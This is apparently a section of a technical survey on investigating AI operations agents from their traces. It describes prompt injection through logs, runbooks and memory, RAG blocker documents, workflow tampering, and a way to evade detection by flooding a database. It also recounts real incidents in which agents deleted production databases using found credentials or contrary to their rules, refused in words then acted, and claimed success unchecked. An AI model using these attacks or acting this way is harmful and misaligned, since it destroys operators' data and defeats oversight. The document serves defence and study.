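**The single-field signal** is harder to evade if the investigator applies the provenance test for planted commands to the diagnosis, by checking whether outsiders can write to every field that supports it. In the example, the diagnosis has three sources, but outsiders can write to all of them (the error log, the ticket and the search query), so this version of the signal is present. The investigator still has to judge which fields support the diagnosis, which is harder than matching the argument of a command.

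**A shared origin** for the alarm and its explanation is easiest to establish when the same requests produce both, as they can in AIOpsDoom. A customer's failed request normally appears in both the error count and the log, so a shared origin alone is weak evidence of an attack. Customer input that also contains a diagnosis of the server is more suspicious. If the attacker triggers the alarm through one channel and plants the explanation through another, similar wording and close timing may still connect them. An agent that runs on a schedule may have no alarm to compare with the explanation.

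To look for **missing confirmation**, the investigator checks whether the agent ran a query that could have disproved the cause, using a source that outsiders can't write to. In the checkout example, that source could be the database's record of dropped connections. The agent on the social network looked up the server's version, which doesn't count because the result would have been the same whether the planted cause was true or false.

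An attacker with several channels can add more text, but can't easily change the database's own record. The attacker can get around this by flooding the database with resource-intensive searches that actually slow it down. The agent's queries then correctly confirm that the database is slow, and the attacker only needs the planted text to suggest a harmful remedy, such as turning off the fraud check to reduce the load.

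**A remedy that lowers security** is a signal that doesn't depend on the number of channels, because the investigator examines the action rather than the evidence. All three of AIOpsDoom's remedies fit this signal, but one is easy to miss because the planted text presented the malicious software source as part of an upgrade to support current encryption. The investigator therefore has to check where the new software came from, as well as whether the version number rose or fell. The signal misses remedies that cause a different kind of harm, such as blocking the payment provider.

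## Poisoned runbooks, memories and shared workflows

Planted text in a runbook or an agent's memory can do harm months later, whereas a planted log line can mislead agents only while they still read that part of the log. Suppose a customer's ticket in March repeats the false claim that releases after version 38 lose their database connection. A support agent summarises the ticket and saves the claim as a note. When checkout slows down in June, an operations agent finds the note and rolls back to version 38.

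| Run | User | What the agent trace contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: answer a ticket | Support staff | The customer's text and the call that saved the note | Any harm |
| June: fix slow checkout | On-call engineer | The note and the rollback | The customer's text |

An investigator who starts from the rollback can reach the March run only through the note, so both traces must record the same identifier for the note. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) points out that an attacker may instead edit a stored document directly, which leaves no first trace and only the harmful run to examine.

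Cai and colleagues studied an incident in GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research summaries. The run's log let the analyst rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, leaving the knowledge base as the suspected source. But the log did not show which function call had brought in the false content, and only narrowed the candidates in the source code from 1,895 to 1,518. Their tool, Origin, groups calls by the kind of source they read from. With it, an analyst found the right call in all eight incidents studied, across five applications. Origin works on applications whose code fixes the order of steps. When the model chooses its next tool itself, as in many operations agents, code analysis generally cannot identify the entry point.

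The delay also changes the odds. Let w be the probability that the false item gets into the store, r the probability that a later run retrieves it, and f the probability that the agent then follows it. If the later runs are independent, the formula for repeated injection attempts becomes

P(harm within m runs) = w × [1 − (1 − r f)ᵐ].

An item that agents rarely retrieve is still dangerous if nobody removes it. With w = 0.5, r = 0.05 and f = 0.5, the chance of harm rises from about 1% in one later run to 46% within 100.

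### A false fix that search ranks highly

Many agents find runbooks through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store and adds the best matches to the model's context. An embedding model E turns the query Q and each document d into lists of numbers, and the search returns the k documents with the highest similarity, sim(E(Q), E(d)). This score measures only how closely a document resembles the query, so a false runbook for slow checkout can rank as high as the true one.

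Early attacks on RAG tried to cause wrong answers to factual questions. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested agents that act on what they retrieve. The agents looked for ways to exploit security flaws and had access to 8,651 articles on earlier attacks. The researchers planted articles that each contained a false technical claim and took 30 to 60 minutes to write. They counted an article as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on its false claim. When the attack succeeded in the full system, search had ranked the planted article at or near the top.

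Whether the agent adopted a claim depended mainly on what it could check the claim against. Park and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, which the table illustrates with checkout examples.

| Kind of claim | What could refute it | Adoption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Files the agent has in front of it | Near zero | "Version 42 sets no time limit on database calls" |
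| Knowledge-verifiable | The model's training | Varies by model | "A database restart never interrupts a payment" |
| Runtime-dependent | Only the behaviour of an outside component | Near universal | "The payment provider drops connections from releases after 38" |

In a test on real vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-documented flaws and accepted false claims about seven flaws published after its training data ended. It rejected a claim about an eleventh flaw, in the database Redis, that an earlier model had accepted. The pattern is plausible, but Park and colleagues used the model's observed responses to decide which category each case belonged in, so the match between category and outcome is partly circular. In some tests they also withheld correct articles, so the model had none to compare with the false one.

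Telling the agent to separate verified claims from unverified ones reduced adoption from 100% to about zero on five runtime-dependent tasks where it could fall back on source code. The instruction makes an agent more cautious, but it doesn't supply the right answer when no good evidence exists. Retrieving several sources helped only when one of them was correct.

In a test closer to operations, the model did not follow a poisoned runbook. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriFleetRCA*, injected four kinds of fault into a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs applications in containers. One runbook told the model, Qwen2.5-14B, to delete the whole namespace, the section of the cluster that holds the failing service. A filter kept that runbook out of 80 analyses. With the filter off, the model read the runbook in all 20 analyses but never recommended the deletion.

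If those 20 analyses were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. They repeated four faults with one bluntly worded runbook, so they are weak evidence about better-written ones. Patel and colleagues expect that a subtler text, which merely calls recreating the namespace standard practice, would pass their filter. The model also had fresh evidence of the real fault, whereas Park's agents lacked such evidence for runtime-dependent claims. An operations agent can often get this evidence, but only if it queries the live system. None of Park's agents tried further checks, such as looking up the exact version of a component.

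### A document that makes the agent refuse

An attacker may only want the agent to do nothing. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document can stop a RAG system from answering a particular question. Part of this "blocker" resembles the expected query, so that search returns it. The rest leads the model to reply that it lacks information, or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. Search returned the blockers for more than 97% of their target queries and never for unrelated ones.

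The attacker must know the exact query, be able to edit the planted document repeatedly and see how the system responds. In operations, the query is easy to know if the harness builds it from a fixed alarm text. Seeing the responses is harder for an outsider, since customers rarely see an operations agent's output. The models in the study, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but one finding may matter more for current models. Models that scored higher on standard safety tests were more vulnerable, because the attack exploits a model's readiness to decline.

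In the checkout incident, a blocked agent would hand the problem to an engineer for lack of evidence, which is also the right response when evidence really is missing. The final message is the same in both cases, but an engineer can tell them apart by checking the retrieved documents. The search in Shafran's study returned five documents, of which the attacker controlled only one. If the other four include a valid runbook for slow checkout and the agent still reports that it found no guidance, the fifth deserves a close look.

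### False entries in an agent's memory

An attacker without write access to an agent's memory can still poison it by getting the agent to store harmful records. MINJA, a 2025 attack, did this using only ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's reported success rates of over 95% for injections and, on most data sets, over 70% for attacks. The paper questions how well these figures would hold up outside the idealised settings of the original tests. It also reports that moderation tools missed the attack because the queries looked harmless, and a request to use a different database reference can be a valid task.

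In the March ticket, the agent instead saves what a tool returned. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discusses an earlier attack of this kind, Zombie Agents, which planted instructions on web pages. That attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it. An attacker may need just one copy if the text closely matches the alarm, because such a note can outrank hundreds of others.

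Filters that inspect each new entry reduce w in the formula, but they work best against openly false or malicious entries. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of memory attacks, found that these filters are much less effective against attacks that combine several entries or lie dormant until a certain context appears. For example, one note might say that version 38 is the approved fallback, and another that the on-call engineer has waived approval for fallbacks. Either note could be true on its own, but together they would support an unapproved rollback to the vulnerable version.

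*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing to memory often and retrieving from it broadly help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Operators could store and retrieve less, but they would lose some of the benefit of memory.

### Errors without an attacker

An agent can fill its own memory with false notes. Suppose it restarts the payment database during a slowdown, and checkout recovers because the evening rush has ended. The agent notes that a restart fixes slow checkout. In later runs, it reads the note, restarts the database and records the same lesson whenever traffic happens to fall. After a few months, its memory contains a dozen matching notes that all stem from one coincidence. Runbooks can accumulate false lessons in the same way. D'Antonio and Xie's agent, for instance, checks resolved incidents for gaps in the documentation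 and suggests edits to the runbook that it will later consult.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this loop with factual questions. At each step the agent retrieved some records, answered, and added its answer to a store from which nothing was ever deleted. If f is the false share of n records and G(f) the probability that the next record is false, the expected change per step is roughly

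Δf = (G(f) − f) / n.

The share of false records in the store rises when the agent's new records are false more often than the existing ones. As the store grows, each new record changes that share less, so early records matter most.

Most runs ended with a store whose records were either nearly all true or nearly all false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended in a middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes had been spread evenly. An average over runs therefore describes very few of the actual stores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with mostly false records in all 20 of its runs, although the researchers had predicted this for fewer than half of the runs with frontier models.

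Models copied false records less often when they already knew the fact. When every retrieved record was false, they copied with probability 0.71 for the least familiar third of the real-world facts and 0.41 for the most familiar third. The facts in an operations agent's notes on one shop's systems are probably unfamiliar to the model.

One defence, a gate that admitted only records consistent with the rest of the store, made the store about 99% false for every model because false records were already the majority. Provenance labels had no effect unless they correlated with the truth. The same number of outside checks helped more when they were made early. In operations, this favours having an engineer review an agent's first notes on a new service over spreading the reviews evenly through the year.

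The researchers planted the first false records themselves, so their study shows how errors persist and spread but not how often agents introduce them. The rates also depend on the retrieval method. Replacing random retrieval with similarity ranking changed the share of captured runs by 50 percentage points.

A self-written error and an attack can leave the same number of matching notes, so the investigator has to trace them back to the earliest one. In an attack like the one in March, the run that saved the first note had already read the claim in text that an outsider could write. With a self-written error, the claim first appears in the model's own output, and the readings before it are real but don't support it. This test fails if the store keeps only a merged summary of the notes. *SHIELDA* recommends restoring a contaminated store to a verified earlier state, so the investigator also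 needs the date of the first bad note.

### Tampered workflows and signed trajectories

Agents in different teams or companies can share what they have learned as workflows, which are graphs of steps with branches for different conditions. A repository collects trajectories (traces of successful runs), and a language model condenses them into a workflow. An attacker who changes the workflow affects every agent that downloads it.

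An attacker may only need to reorder a workflow's steps. Suppose the checkout workflow first tests whether the older version can read current orders and then rolls back. If the attacker swaps the two steps, each is still reasonable on its own, but the test comes too late. In *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks*, Li, Chen and Li (2026) tested reordering, deleting, inserting and altering steps. In the worst case, reordering cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 83.5% to 10.4%.

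Their defence checks the workflow against the runs behind it:

1. Each contributing agent signs a fingerprint of its trajectory with a private key. The repository can't alter the trajectory later without invalidating the signature.
2. The repository compares trajectories for the same task and filters out those with unusual content or results.
3. An agent that downloads a workflow also fetches signed trajectories for the steps up to the next branch, and verifies the signatures.
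4. The agent checks each step against these trajectories for order, operations and results, with a language model judging whether the meanings match. It accepts the step only if the fixed checks pass and enough trajectories support it.
5. At a branch, the agent chooses a path and fetches trajectories for that path only.

The support for a step v is the share of K trajectories that are consistent with it:

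α = (1/K) × (number of trajectories consistent with v).

Detection improved as K rose to about 10 and then levelled off. Averaged over five test sets, the method detected 79.97% of tampered workflows and wrongly rejected 14.6% of sound ones. A language model that judged the steps without signed trajectories detected about 47%. Li and colleagues also report average detection of 77.5% in a second set of results, apparently for the same verifier.

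The false alarms would be a serious problem where tampering is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 workflows had been tampered with, these rates would give 8 correct detections and about 144 false alarms.

On simple tasks, verification increased response time by between 8% and 20%. On one set of maths problems, for example, it rose from 3.94 to 4.71 seconds. In a separate test on workflows with two to six branching points, verification took up to 382 seconds, compared with up to 887 seconds when the agent fetched trajectories for every path. Even the shorter time would be a long delay during an outage.

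A valid signature shows who submitted a trajectory and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the run was sound. The defence therefore relies on the filter and on most contributors being honest. The filter classified 92.8% of trajectories correctly, but 90% of them were valid, so accepting every trajectory would have scored 90%. The tests used small models on maths, programming and fact-checking, so it is unknown how well the method works on runbooks.

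### The Amazon Q Developer incident

In July 2025 an outsider planted an instruction in the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to the Amazon Web Services (2025) bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, the attacker added code to the extension's public repository using an access token that had broader permissions than it needed. Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84. The code was supposed to pass the instruction to Amazon's command-line agent on each user's computer.

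The release reached users, but a syntax error in the planted code kept it from working. Amazon reported that the code changed no customer's systems, and the company replaced the credentials and released version 1.85. The incident shows that such an instruction can get through a large company's release process, but not whether the agent would have obeyed it.

If the attack had worked, a victim's agent trace could have contained the instruction and the deletions, but the record of who wrote the instruction was in Amazon's repository. Signing the release would not have helped, because the planted code went out through the official process.

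### Signals that need several runs

An investigator with traces from many runs can look for patterns around a stored item. The examples in the table are invented.

| Signal | Example | Typical false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual writer | A support account edits the checkout runbook for the first time | A new engineer, or a migration that rewrites every item | A stolen engineer's account |
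| Retrieval that age and topic don't explain | A two-day-old note on payments turns up in 40% of searches, including those about email | A general note that applies to many services | An item that matches one rare query |
| Failed runs that share an item | Most failed rollbacks followed the same note | A sound runbook for a difficult kind of incident | Harm that the shop recorded as success |
| Refusals that begin after someone adds a document | Refusals on slow checkout rise from 3 in 60 runs to 17 in 20 | A model update on the same day | A blocker that predates the records |

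To check whether the document is causing refusals, the investigator can look at the refusal rate in incidents where the agent didn't retrieve it. If that rate also jumped, a model update is a more likely explanation. The retrieval signal would miss blocker documents like Shafran's, because search never returned them for unrelated queries.

Shared items need a more careful comparison. Suppose the shop has traces of 200 runs, and in 40 of them the agent read a note that recommends restarting the payment database.

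| Incident type | Read the note | Failed | Did not read it | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 30 | 18 (60%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Other | 10 | 4 (40%) | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| All | 40 | 22 (55%) | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Overall, runs that read the note failed 4.4 times as often. But database incidents are harder, and agents are more likely to read the note during them. To allow for this, the investigator can work out how many of the 40 runs would have failed at the rates of runs that didn't read the note:

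30 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.10 = 10.

The actual number was 22, so the ratio falls to 2.2. The note still looks suspicious, but much less so than the totals suggest.

An investigator who searches the whole store can also flag harmless notes by chance. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless notes would flag about 25 out of 500. A flagged note therefore needs separate support, such as an unusual writer or a claim that the live system contradicts.

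The count should cover every run that retrieved the note, not just those that cited it. In 25 analyses of one network fault in Patel and colleagues' tests, the model never cited a line that showed the cause, even when it named the cause correctly. The investigator should also leave out notes that an agent read only after its run had gone wrong. Agents in trouble tend to search more, so a harmless note can appear in many failed runs because those runs lasted longer.

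## How a wrong belief becomes an unsafe action

The false note about releases after version 38 does the shop no harm until a command depends on it. An agent that can only write reports will produce a misleading report, and an engineer may still catch the mistake. For the belief itself to damage the shop, four conditions must hold:

- **A tool can act on it.** The agent has a rollback call, or a general command line that can do the same thing.
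- **The permissions are wide enough.** The account behind the tool may change checkout in production.
- **No gate tests the premise.** Nothing outside the model checks whether those releases really lose their connection.
- **There is no way back.** Nobody can undo the change before it does harm.

Removing any one of these prevents or limits the damage. Taking away the tool is the most reliable option because no planted text can restore it. However, a general command line gives the agent almost every tool the operator left out, so Bilal and colleagues advise against granting broad command-line access by default. Undoing an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it cannot take back leaked data.

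### A gate with three tests

Bilal and colleagues propose that every write action pass a gate that the model cannot bypass:

g(a, E, Π) = 1 if Π(a) = 1 and I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The model proposes the action a, and separate software runs it only if g = 1. Π is the operator's policy on access and changes. Applying a to the system's state x gives the state x ⊕ a, and I equals 1 if that state satisfies the invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Integrity(E) tests the provenance and consistency of the evidence in the agent trace. This design is a proposal that the survey did not test.

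Suppose the shop writes these rules. The policy lets the agent roll back checkout with an engineer's approval but forbids changes to security settings. The invariants require that the live release have no known security hole and be able to read every stored order. The evidence test requires that every fact behind the action have a source that outsiders cannot write to, that the sources agree, and that live readings be less than five minutes old. (The age limit is an addition to the proposal.) The table assumes that the engineer approves every request.

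| Variant of the checkout incident | Policy | Resulting state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback after a colleague has shipped version 43 | Pass | Pass | Fail: the release reading is 13 minutes old |
| Turning off the fraud check, as text in the error log recommends | Fail | Pass | Fail: only a customer's text supports it |
| Rollback to version 38 because of a cause planted in the error log | Pass | Fail: known security hole | Fail: only a customer's text supports it |
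| The same rollback in June, because of a stored note without its source | Pass | Fail: known security hole | Pass, wrongly |
| Rollback to version 41, which cannot read the new order format | Pass | Fail: unreadable orders | Pass |
| Rollback of a healthy release because all telemetry shares a faulty timer | Pass | Pass | Pass, wrongly |

Only the evidence test stops the outdated rollback, and only the state test stops the rollback based on the June note. No test stops the last rollback, but the shop can easily reverse it by redeploying version 42.

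The gate has no more direct access to the true state x than the agent does, so its state test has to rely on an inventory or a model of the system. If the shop's list of vulnerable releases omits version 38, the rollback in June passes every test. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that a gate protects only the properties its model covers.

A change can also break an invariant temporarily. If the agent restarts all of checkout's servers at once, the shop works before and after the restart but cannot take payments for about a minute in between. According to the survey, network changes must therefore preserve the invariants throughout a rollout.

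It also suggests limiting risk directly. For a proposed change Δ,

Risk(Δ) = α × Blast(Δ) + β × Novelty(Δ) + γ × (1 − Coverage(Δ)),

where Blast estimates how much of the system the change could affect, Novelty measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how well tests exercise what it touches. The operator chooses the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a familiar rollback with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.15. An untested deletion of a whole database, with values of 1, 0.9 and 0, scores 0.98. If the agent may act alone only up to 0.3, it needs a person for the deletion. The score does not depend on the agent's diagnosis, so it limits the harm even when false evidence has passed the integrity test.

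A person who approves changes can also miss a false premise. Bilal and colleagues warn that fatigue and misplaced trust weaken approval, and that frequent requests with little information encourage people to approve out of habit. They want the reviewer to see the exact change, its preconditions, the completed checks, the rollback plan and links to the evidence. In the delayed checkout run, a request with these details could have shown the engineer at 14:24 that the release reading was from 14:12.

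### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April. The most detailed account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, who wrote it about 30 hours later. He describes these steps:

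1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It decided, without being asked, to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
4. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
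5. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the mismatch and the token's original purpose. The claim that the agent meant to delete only a staging volume has weaker support, because it comes from the explanation the agent wrote afterwards.

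The first three conditions for damage all held. The agent could send requests to Railway, and the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although its dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours. Crane writes that both Cursor's instructions and his own project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without a request. But these rules were text for the model to follow, so they could not block a command the way a gate can.

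Crane and Railway disagree about token permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. However, these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do, so they only partly address Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could delete data.

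Railway eventually recovered the database, so the first reports about the backups were too pessimistic. Crane wrote that the deletion had also destroyed the volume's backups and that the newest usable copy was three months old. He restored that copy, and his customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS later got all its data back, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

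According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disasters. He does not say which copy Railway used. One reply in the Railway help forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* attributes the recovery to a snapshot that Railway keeps for such cases. A copy therefore most likely survived where the customer could not reach it. For more than a day, PocketOS did not know that the data could be recovered. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups.

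### A production database used as scratch space

In July 2026 an agent erased another production database by running a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database on its own. These details come only from the developer's Reddit post, as relayed by Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

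The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. Prisma makes this comparison using a temporary database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for this purpose, so Prisma emptied that database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old files did not describe them. The agent then stopped and reported the damage. The developer restored much of the data from backups and other sources.

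Antipov describes the error as confusing production with a temporary environment. The agent may instead have known which database it was using but not that Prisma would empty it. The command and its address would look the same in the agent trace either way. A read-only database account would have prevented the loss in both cases. A gate that recognised write actions only by words such as "delete" would have let the command through, so a gate also has to check the arguments.

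How to recover data depends on how it was lost. In the Railway thread, a customer had erased data from inside a database, which the same reply described as a very different scenario from deleting a whole volume. An operator who relies on a provider's safeguards should therefore test recovery from both kinds of loss.

### Unsafe runs that complete the task

In both incidents the damage was obvious within minutes, but *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can do something unsafe and still complete its assigned task. The researchers planted attacks in 328 variants of office-type tasks. The attack text appeared in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory or an outside tool. They ran every variant once with each of 20 combinations of harness and model, for 6,560 runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent attempted a prohibited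 action or if a prohibited consequence occurred.

Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe. Agents completed the task in 4,344 (97%) of the unsafe runs, compared with about 86% of the other runs. The gap may be partly because the other runs include those that broke down. An operator who reviews only unfinished tasks would miss nearly all the unsafe runs.

Zhou and colleagues also recorded where evidence of the unsafe behaviour appeared, using seven checkpoints. These cover reading input, judging its source and authority, planning, running tools, contacting outside systems, changing state and delivering the result. Evidence appeared at two or more checkpoints in 97.74% of the unsafe runs and at three or more in 86.73%. In 818 unsafe runs, 810 of which had completed the task, the delivered result contained no such evidence. An investigator would have to read the earlier steps to find it.

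In 1,198 unsafe runs (27%), the agent both misjudged a source or its authority and formed a faulty plan. In 880 of these, evidence of a problem also appeared in a tool call, contact with an outside system or the delivered result. These 880 runs are the benchmark's closest evidence that a wrong belief led to an action. But the checkpoints show only that the problems occurred in the same run, and a rule-based program assigned the checkpoints without blinded human validation. A single action can also leave evidence at several checkpoints, so the 97.74% figure does not show that the agent had two separate chances to stop.

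### Refusals that don't hold and calls that repeat

An agent can recognise that an action is wrong and carry it out a few steps later. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call this safety drift. They tested seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four tasks with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". They scored the agent's words and its actions separately as 0 or 1 and took the difference:

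Gap = Aligned text − Aligned action

Four of the seven models had a gap of 1, which means they refused in words but then made tool calls that counted as unsafe. In one run, the agent refused, read the patient database several times and then wrote code to remove the record. The scoring rule for this task expected no tool calls, so a model that only read a file can also have a gap of 1.

Yu and colleagues attribute the drift to how the harness handles a refusal. The harness treats the refusal as more text in the context and still prompts the model for another step. A constraint in operations can fail in the same way. The checkout agent may write at step 3 that nobody should restart the payment database while customers are paying, then restart it at step 9 because nothing enforced the constraint.

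The paper uses "operational hallucination" for actions that fit the agent's own reasoning but not the state of its environment or task. The criterion for detecting it is three identical tool calls in a row. In one harmless task, an agent had to calculate an average from a file. It found the correct value early but repeated the calculation until it reached the limit of ten turns. Only Llama 3.1 met the criterion on that task, whereas three models met it on the request to delete the record.

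Each model ran each task only once, so these counts show that such failures occur but not how often. The team also proposes a supervision layer that compares each tool call with constraints the agent has stated and ends runs that make no progress. When they replayed the recorded runs, the layer's detection code flagged every case of safety drift. But that code came from the scorer they had used to analyse the same runs, so its accuracy on new runs is unknown.

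### Failures in ITBench

ITBench, a benchmark of IT automation tasks, is closer to the work of an operations agent. Agents succeeded in 13.8% of its reliability tasks in early results cited by Bilal and colleagues. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, February 2026) reports results from 310 runs on incidents in simulated production systems. The metric was mean recall, roughly the share of correct answers that appeared in the agent's short list.

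| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure types per failed run | Runs that lost earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Recall gives credit for partly correct answers, so these figures do not show how much success rates have improved since the early results. They also cover only models available by February 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

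The failure types come from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which sorts 14 types into three categories. System design failures include repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not knowing when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task and taking actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning. Task verification failures include stopping too early and checking the result incorrectly.

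Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones more strongly than any other failure. Sebin and colleagues report that, for Gemini, it was 52% higher in failed runs than in successful ones. Gemini often found the right indications but ended the run before confirming them. The researchers list incorrect verification as both a fatal and a recoverable failure, so its presence alone does not show that a run failed. They recommend that the harness require outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm, before the agent can finish. This would stop an agent from declaring success too early, but it would not catch the delayed rollback, because checkout was fast afterwards.

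Agents often took actions that didn't match their stated reasoning. This happened in 92% of Kimi's failed runs and 94% of GPT-OSS's runs, compared with 31% for Gemini. A correct diagnosis in the trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the next command follows from it.

### Signals in the agent's actions

A program can search agent traces for six signals about actions rather than the evidence behind them. In the table, τᵢ is again the i-th tool call and yᵢ is its output.

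| Signal | Rule for the agent trace | A sound run that also meets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive call without a read of its target | No earlier output describes the object that the call deletes or overwrites | The agent deletes a temporary file that it created itself |
| Credential from outside the task | A call uses a credential that the harness did not issue for the run | An engineer told the agent where to find the token |
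| Repeated calls with unchanged results | τᵢ = τᵢ₊₁ = τᵢ₊₂ and yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ₊₂ | The agent watches a recovered service to see if it stays stable |
| Earlier constraint absent from later steps | A call breaks a stated limit, and no text in between lifts it | The engineer lifted the limit by phone |
| Success claimed without a check | The final message reports success, but no read follows the last write | The write tool itself confirmed the new state |
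| Repeated gate refusals | The gate rejects several calls with the same purpose | The gate's rule is too strict |

**The credential signal** would have appeared in the PocketOS run before the deletion, if Crane's account is right. To detect it, the harness has to record which credential each call used. It can store a fingerprint of the token so the trace does not expose the token.

**The target signal** depends on matching identifiers. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of characters that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. An investigator would look for an earlier output that linked this string to an environment. The July deletion is harder to detect because the target appeared as an argument of a comparison, so a program that checks only obvious deletions would miss it.

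Repetition alone is weak evidence of failure. Kimi repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, and Gemini repeated steps less often in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Counting only repeated steps that return the same result removes some false alarms. Repeated writes deserve more attention than repeated reads because they can do further damage, as when each restart of a database interrupts payments.

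When an agent violates a constraint it was given earlier, the investigator should check whether the constraint was still in the model's input at the time of the call. If it was, the model failed to follow it. If the harness had cut it from the context to save space, the failure began in the harness, and the fix is to keep the constraint in the context or enforce it with a gate.

**An unchecked success claim** matters most after a write. A tool's message that it finished doesn't show that the change worked, so the investigator should look for a later reading of the system the change was supposed to repair.

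**Gate refusals** are most informative when the trace includes the reason. A refusal for missing approval may only show that the agent asked too early, whereas several refusals for the same broken invariant suggest that the agent is still relying on a false premise. Bilal and colleagues want operators to count attempted violations separately from executed ones and to record attempts to bypass the gate. For example, after the gate refuses a rollback to version 38, the agent might edit the version number in checkout's configuration file. A search for repeated rollback calls would miss that edit, so the investigator has to compare the intended effects of the calls. If the harness records only the calls that ran, the refusal will appear only in the gate's own log.

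## Finding the cause of a failure from the trace

Trace signals help an investigator pick out suspicious runs, but one run can contain signs of several causes. To find the actual cause, the investigator starts from the damage and works backward:

1. State the harmful effect: what changed in the live system, and when.
2. Find the write action that made the change, by matching its target, time and account.
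3. Follow the call's arguments and stated grounds back to the outputs they could have come from.
4. Test each of these sources for age, conflict and authorship.
5. Replay the run with one piece of evidence removed or corrected, and see whether the agent still makes the harmful call.

The first four stages use existing records to identify possible causes. Only the replay can show whether the action depended on one of them, and the replay needs a testbed.

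### A rollback with two suspects

Suppose a stranger downloads the shop's customer addresses one night in June through the known security hole in version 38. The deployment log shows that version 38 had gone live at 14:15:30 that afternoon, under the operations agent's account. The time and the target match call 6 in this invented trace:

| Call | Time | Tool call and arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
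| 1 | 14:10:20 | get_alarm(service=checkout) | Response time 2.4 s, limit 0.8 s |
| 2 | 14:10:50 | list_releases(service=checkout, since=12:00) | Version 42 live at 14:00, replacing version 41 |
| 3 | 14:11:20 | search_logs(service=checkout, level=error) | 60 rejected orders; a field in one claims that 38 was the last stable release and that later ones lose their database connection |
| 4 | 14:12:00 | get_runbook(name=checkout-latency) | Revision 6: roll back to 38, the last stable release |
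| 5 | 14:13:10 | request_approval(action=rollback, to=38, reason="last stable release") | Approved at 14:14:00 |
| 6 | 14:14:10 | rollback(service=checkout, to=38) | Version 38 live at 14:15:30 |
| 7 | 14:20:40 | query_metrics(service=checkout) | Response time 0.3 s |

Version 42 was slow, and a rollback to 41 would have been right. The harmful part of the call is the number 38. It appears in the outputs of calls 3 and 4 but not in the release list, which contains only 41 and 42. The reason in the approval request fits both outputs, so the investigator tests both sources.

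| Test | Text in the error log | Runbook, revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Age at the rollback | A few minutes | Four months |
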